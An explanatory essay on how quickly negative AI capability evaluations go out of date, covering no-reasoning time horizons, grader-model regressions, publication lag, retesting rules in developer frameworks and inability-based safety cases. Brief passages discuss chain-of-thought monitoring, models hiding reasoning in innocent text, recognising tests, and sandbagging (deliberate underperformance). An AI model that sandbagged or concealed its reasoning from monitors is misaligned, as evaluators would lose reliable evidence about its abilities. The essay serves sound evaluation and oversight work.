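Reasoning models write out their thoughts, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it compute more and refer back to earlier results. Models are far weaker without a chain of thought, and their performance without one has improved more slowly.

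In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from reasoning in writing. They estimated time horizons with the same method as Kwa and colleagues. GPT-5.5, one of the best models tested, had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% range of 167 to 691 days.

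A negative result of this kind should last longer than most. A model's horizon has to double 3.3 times to go from three-minute questions to 30-minute ones. That takes about three years and five months at 373 days per doubling, compared with one year at 3.6 months per doubling. The slower rate is uncertain, so the time could be anywhere from a year and a half to more than six years.

This limit matters for safety because some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous plans, which works best if the model can't make a complicated plan without writing it down. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of human reasoning might be enough to recognize that a situation is a test, but probably not to plan a long-term bid for power. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

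These figures could be too low. Reasoning models don't normally answer immediately, and better prompts might improve their results. A model could also hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text, which this test doesn't measure. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the human times, but the doubling time changed little when the team used only questions with measured times. It was between 246 and 387 days in every subject. The trend data end with GPT-5.5, so a newer training method could already have changed the trend.

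Ward and colleagues found that their trend diverged from METR's after GPT-4, because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. Slow growth without written reasoning therefore doesn't mean that the same models are improving slowly in normal use, and failure without it is weak evidence about what an ordinary agent can do.

### Newer versions that did worse

A newer model can also fail where its predecessor succeeded. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, a task that search companies often give to these models. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. With one prompt, the model gave the grade directly, and with the other, it rated how well the passage answered a list of questions.

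The table shows results for three small OpenAI models on one of the two query sets. Exact agreement is the share of passages that the model and a person graded the same. The correlation measures how closely the model's grades rise and fall with the human grades.

| Model | Exact agreement, direct prompt | Correlation, direct prompt | Exact agreement, question list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.8% | 0.61 | 39.0% |
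| GPT-5 Mini | 35.6% | 0.56 | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1% | 0.58 | 44.5% |

Agreement fell by 20 points from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini with the direct prompt and did not recover in the next version. With the question list, it rose by 6 points. The correlation fell only slightly, so the newer models could still tell better passages from worse ones almost as well. They may mainly have drawn the lines between grades in different places. Yu and colleagues found that the causes of such losses included reading the criteria too strictly, giving too much weight to particular details, and matching keywords superficially.

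Alibaba's small Qwen models had an even larger drop. With the question list, agreement fell from 47.9% with Qwen2.5-7B to 15.2% with Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56.4% with Qwen3.5-9B. Someone who tested only Qwen3-8B would have found a failure that the versions before and after it didn't share. Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large, because scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the test three times on Google's Gemini Flash models.

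A better average can hide losses on individual items. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of the passages wrong that the older version had graded correctly. A company that relied on those answers would have noticed the loss more than the overall improvement.

These were small models grading short passages, so the results may not carry over to large agents, but they matter when a language model grades the agent's work. If the evaluator upgrades the grader between the original test and the rerun, the scores can change even if the agents perform equally well. Evaluators can avoid this by regrading the old runs with the new grader, or by first checking the new grader against human grades.

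For large agents, the evidence of such losses is more informal. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wants, a weakness that had seemed to be gone. When the model was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company still needed to make the new models more pleasant to work with.

### Why some failures last

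The most common explanation for slow progress in judgment is that training lacks automatic feedback. A developer can generate millions of programming problems and have a computer check every answer, but it may take months to find out whether a research idea was good. The faster progress that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics fits this explanation, and so does the contrast between TASTE and TasteVal.

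METR's older tasks provide less support for it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for task features that might explain why models do better on some tasks than on others of similar length. The effects were small and mostly indistinguishable from chance. One feature, whether a task needs only known approaches, was barely significant on one measure. But METR chose tasks that a program could score, so the study couldn't compare them with tasks that only a person can judge. The author still believes that models' abilities are uneven and suspects that the pattern is clearer outside METR's suite.

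If feedback is the obstacle, a developer could get around it for a particular test. TASTE has an answer key, and a company could pay researchers to label thousands of similar pairs and train a model on them. The model might then soon pass, but it would be hard to tell whether it had learned to recognize good research or just the labelers' preferences.

Poor elicitation is a better explanation for some of the other results. Much of the fall in agreement after the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini seems to come from keeping the prompt fixed, because agreement rose with the other prompt after the same update. A clearer description of what experts look for might also improve scores on TASTE. Models might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below their ability. Mowshowitz warns that users have to watch for this with GPT-6.2 Astra, though there is no direct evidence that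 it affected the TASTE result. Poor elicitation is a less convincing explanation for the shortfall on real work at OpenAI and Google, where the people using the models know them well and have strong reasons to get good results.

The judgment tests may also be too new to show whether the failures will last. Models failed UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks for 17 months before the first success, and TASTE was only three months old when Wang reran it.

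The expiry formula gives a rough estimate of the change to expect in that time. A guess on TASTE has a 50% chance of being correct, so a model that knew the answer to 20% of the pairs and guessed the rest would score about 60%. Likewise, the human score of 77% corresponds to knowing 54%. With GPT-5's slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 20% to 54% would take about ten months. After three months, the expected score would be only about 64%. A test with 92 pairs can't reliably distinguish 64% from 60%, so even a skill that was improving as fast as programming could have shown no gain in November.

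Scores near or below 50% are somewhat worse than that, which is weak evidence that this skill is not keeping pace. If the best models still score near 60% in summer 2027, when the formula predicts they will match human researchers, the evidence will be much stronger.

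## How long to rely on a published estimate

A negative result starts to go out of date when the tested model is released, but most readers first see the result when the study is published. More than a year may pass between the two, which is longer than some of the expiry times the formula gives.

### Publication delay

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study in which GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ often gave people wrong health advice. GPT-4o came out in spring 2024, and by the time Axios wrote about the study, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. Another study, led by a Brown University researcher, tested GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku as therapists. Some findings can outlast the models tested. The bad advice in the Oxford study came mostly from how people asked their questions, and people's habits may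 change more slowly than models.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models and measured the time from the release of the newest model tested to publication. The median was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. It rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then dipped to 531 in 2026. Developers also replaced models faster. The share of publications that appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model tested rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026. The sample is not random and includes many medical studies, but Gabashvili cites a separate count of 5,343 medical papers with a similar median of 14.2 months.

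Slow peer review explains only part of this delay. For the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model's median age was 299 days when the journal received the manuscript, and the journal then took a median of 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, had a median delay of 218 days.

The most rigorous studies may test the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that randomized trials tested models nearly 14 months older than those in its baseline study type. Gabashvili found no clear link between a model's age and how complex the evaluation was.

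Many researchers also test a model that is behind the best one from the start, often because they choose a cheaper version. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of each test. The median gap was 10.45 points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about nine months of recent progress. In the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, the gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the test dates for the other papers, so the larger figure is less certain.

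An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested, which makes it easy to apply an old score to new models.

### Retesting rules

AI developers can test their own models before release, and their safety frameworks set out when to test them again. A framework can require a new assessment after a set period, after a set increase in training compute, when a new model is ready, or when better elicitation raises an existing model's performance. The table compares three company frameworks with the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

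| Framework or law | What triggers a new assessment or report | Earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 3 to 6 months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model | 3 months, later 6, or four times the effective compute |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A new frontier model, or a significant update | More than twice the effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | A new frontier model, or a later version with materially better performance | Six times the effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
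| EU code of practice | 6 months for a developer's most capable models, or a change that undermines the earlier safety argument | None |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model, and every 3 months for risks from internal use | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report on all the company's public models every three to six months. A new model does not by itself require a new report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

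The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a three-month testing interval. Anthropic missed it by three days in 2024 and then extended it to six months to avoid what it called "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Versions 2.0 to 2.2 also called for a full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, so a model could need a new assessment even if it had not changed.

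Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) nor the third version of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) sets a fixed interval for repeating evaluations. Google DeepMind replaced its fixed compute and time triggers with a judgment about whether performance has materially improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

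The EU code lists several changes that can undermine a safety argument, including further training, new tools and more computing power during use. SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and to review their frameworks every year. They must also send a state office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

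AI agents now improve more in a given interval than they used to. When time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Anthropic's reports can also describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so a report may be seven months out of date when the next one appears. The separate analyses should cover the largest jumps in capability between reports, provided Anthropic recognizes them.

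### Safety cases that rest on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When the argument is that the system can't cause the harm, the evidence is usually a set of tests it failed, such as those in RepliBench. Under Anthropic's current policy, a safety case about sabotage by a misaligned model may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to also include evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's behavior.

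A safety case based on a negative evaluation needs a margin between what the model can do in the test and what would be dangerous. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the test understated the model's ability, and that users will find better scaffolds or spend more on tokens after release. If the developer wants the case to cover the model while training continues, the margin also has to allow for what the model will learn.

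Anthropic's first policy expressed the margin in training compute. Its tests were meant to trigger while a model would still need at least six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. A developer could then train somewhat further before the next test without reaching that level. But Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the margin.

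The EU code calls for a margin that accounts for later capability gains and weak elicitation, but does not specify how large the margin should be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the EU code and SB 53, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

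It also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk would stop holding. For a case based on inability, these should include:

- a more capable model, or further training of the same one
- a success on the dangerous task, or on an easier task the case depends on
- a new scaffold, tool or budget that clearly raises scores
- the theft or publication of the weights, which would let others fine-tune the model
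- the planned retest date, if nobody has repeated the test by then

A developer should stop arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability once it can no longer rule that capability out, without waiting for proof. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model after several days of tests. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had kept arguing until then that Astra lacked these abilities, it would have relied on a false claim for another 25 days.

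According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, even though its policy did not yet require one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation.

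### Working out a retest date

Suppose an agent built on the best available model fails a task in 12 attempts out of 12. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 22%, and a cautious evaluator should start from that figure instead of zero. Going from 22% to 50% raises the logit by 1.26. With GPT-5's slope, each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.565, so the rise takes

$$\frac{0-(-1.26)}{0.565} \approx 2.2 \text{ doublings}$$

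The best agents could reach a 50% chance of success in about 8 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in about 16 months if it doubles every 7 months.

This date is for planning and is not a forecast, because 22% is close to the worst case. If we start by treating every success rate as equally likely, the expected rate after 12 failures is about 7%. Even odds of success would then be 16 months away at the faster rate of progress and 32 months away at the slower one.

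The months are counted from when the tested model was the best available, usually soon after its release. The median publication in Gabashvili's sample appears almost 16 months after the release of its newest model. If a study with that delay reported these 12 failures, the best agents on the day of publication could already have a 50% success rate at the slower rate of progress. At the faster rate, their success rate could be as high as 77%.

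For a dangerous ability, waiting until an agent could succeed half the time is too late. At the faster rate, the 22% bound rises to 31% after three months and 42% after six. An evaluator can instead choose the highest acceptable success rate and work backward to the number of failed attempts needed today. The table lists these numbers for a limit of 10% per attempt.

| Months until the next test | Failures needed, doubling every 7 months | Failures needed, doubling every 3.6 months |
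|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 36 | 45 |
| 6 | 46 | 71 |
| 12 | 73 | 179 |

Twelve failures would not support a 10% limit even on the day of the test. That would take 29 failures with no successes. To support the limit for six months at the faster rate, the bound on the day of the test has to be about 4%, which takes another 42 failures, or 71 in total, still with no successes. If an attacker can try many times, the limit per attempt has to be much lower than 10%, which takes more failures to support.

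These figures assume independent runs and smooth progress, but one new model can change the result at once, as happened on the Zero Energy range. The retest should therefore happen no later than the calculated date, and sooner if a significantly more capable model appears. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, since February 2024, models have stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks, so a new leader will usually arrive well before the eight months end.

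### What a negative result should report

Readers can make this calculation, or judge whether it applies, only if the study gives them enough information.

| What to report | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | One product name can cover several versions |
| Dates of the tests | They show which models were available |
| Scaffold, tools and settings | A rerun has to reproduce them, including the reasoning setting |
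| Token, time and cost limits | A larger budget might have changed the result |
| Attempts per task | They determine the upper bound on the success rate |
| Elicitation effort | It suggests how far the score may be below the ceiling |
| Partial progress | It distinguishes a near miss from an early failure |
| Expected retest date | It tells readers when to stop relying on the result |

A laboratory can report all of this in a short statement. For example, it might write that it tested a named version of a model from March 3 to 14, using version 2.1 of its own scaffold, high reasoning effort, and at most 10 million tokens per attempt. The agent failed all 12 attempts. Its best attempt passed three of five milestones, and results were still improving with more tokens at the limit. Two engineers spent a week improving the prompts and tools but did not fine-tune the model. The laboratory plans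 to repeat the test by November, or sooner if a new model passes the fourth milestone.

Readers of this statement, unlike those who saw only "0%", would know not to treat the failure as the limit of the model's ability, because the agent was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

Much of this information is missing from published studies. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they checked gave the date of the test. Of the papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that seven of 40 publications gave a precise, dated model identifier and three had clearly updated their evidence with newer models. The 40 publications were deliberately selected, so those shares may not hold for the literature as a whole.

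Researchers can't always supply the details. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* recorded the date of every query and the model name on the screen, but it used chat websites, where some companies did not show the exact build and the researchers could not control the temperature. Testing a dated version of the model through the developer's API often avoids both problems.

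Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting tests of existing models on applied tasks. Reporting standards for clinical trials and prediction models do not cover such tests. They want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to require it. Readers can use it to spot that a paper omits its reasoning setting, but someone would have to rerun the test to find out whether that setting affected the result.

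Authors can also separate findings that will age quickly from those that should last. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, which covers methods for detecting AI agents' work in public code. They expected their general advice to stay fairly stable, but not the specific signs that identify each agent, so they put those signs in an online repository that other researchers can update. A benchmark team could likewise put its scores in an updatable repository and keep the original paper as a record of the method.

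### The cost of frequent retesting

If evaluators ran a full test every time a new model took the lead, they might have to run about seven a year. Each test would add computing costs and take staff time to set up and review, and evaluators would have to replace tests that models had solved with harder ones.

Frequent testing can also make each test worse. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. A hurried evaluator may miss a gain much larger than a few months of progress would bring. In the example above, three months at the faster rate raises the bound from 22% to 31%, while a change of scaffold nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. So a careful test from three months ago can be better evidence about a model than a careless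 one from last week.

That argument supports a longer interval only for the same model. When a new model comes out, an evaluator with limited time may have to accept a rougher test of it.

Automation reduces the effort of testing. The Decoder's 2025 article *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, an OpenAI safety executive, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". OpenAI now runs automated tests before release and considers slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

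Other evaluators could do something similar by running a small, cheap set of tasks on every new model and repeating the full evaluation when scores rise clearly. The tasks have to be hard enough that scores can still rise. GPT-5.6 Sol was already near the top of Irregular's network-attack tests, so those scores were little help in predicting the jump on Zero Energy. Partial progress on a few difficult tasks would be a better warning sign than a high score on many easy ones.

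How often to retest should also depend on how much harm a wrong estimate could do. A company deciding whether an agent can handle its invoices can wait to retest until it next considers buying one. A developer that relies on a model's inability to attack computer networks has to know whether a stronger model also lacks that ability before giving people access to it.

### When the model stays the same

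A negative result can last much longer if it concerns one unchanged model. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the model does not learn from its users' conversations. Recalling earlier chats or looking up documents does not change the weights either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation of such a frozen model stays valid until the next update.

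A negative result can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change, because a better scaffold or a larger token budget may raise the model's score. How much the score rises depends on how the first test was run. METR's scaffolds were already well developed, so there was little to gain from improving them further, but larger token budgets clearly raised scores on UK AISI's hacking tasks. An old negative result is most trustworthy if the evaluators tried several scaffolds and kept increasing the token budget until it stopped helping.

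The EU code similarly lets a developer skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use have not changed. If a hospital keeps the same version of a model in the same setup, the original test can stay relevant for years, as long as the patients and the work stay similar. The release of a newer model is no reason to discard the result, unless the hospital is deciding whether to switch.

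Users first have to know that the model is frozen. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, agree with a critic of their review that a label such as "GPT-4" can refer to versions that behave differently. A stored copy of a model with public weights avoids this problem, but other people's fine-tuned copies may still succeed where the original failed.

With continual learning, a published estimate would no longer describe a fixed model, because the model's weights would change as it serves users. After six months, users may be interacting with a model that nobody has tested. It could become better at hacking by learning from security researchers, or less likely to refuse dangerous requests by learning from users who object to refusals, most of whom have a legitimate purpose. Repeated testing would not fully solve the problem, since the model might also learn from the tests.

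The Oxford piece says the leading models are still fairly far from continual learning at scale. For systems that use it, the piece suggests measuring how much the model differs from the version that evaluators tested, and retesting automatically when the difference is too large. It also suggests that evaluators state how long they expect each result to remain valid. Methods for setting such limits are still immature.
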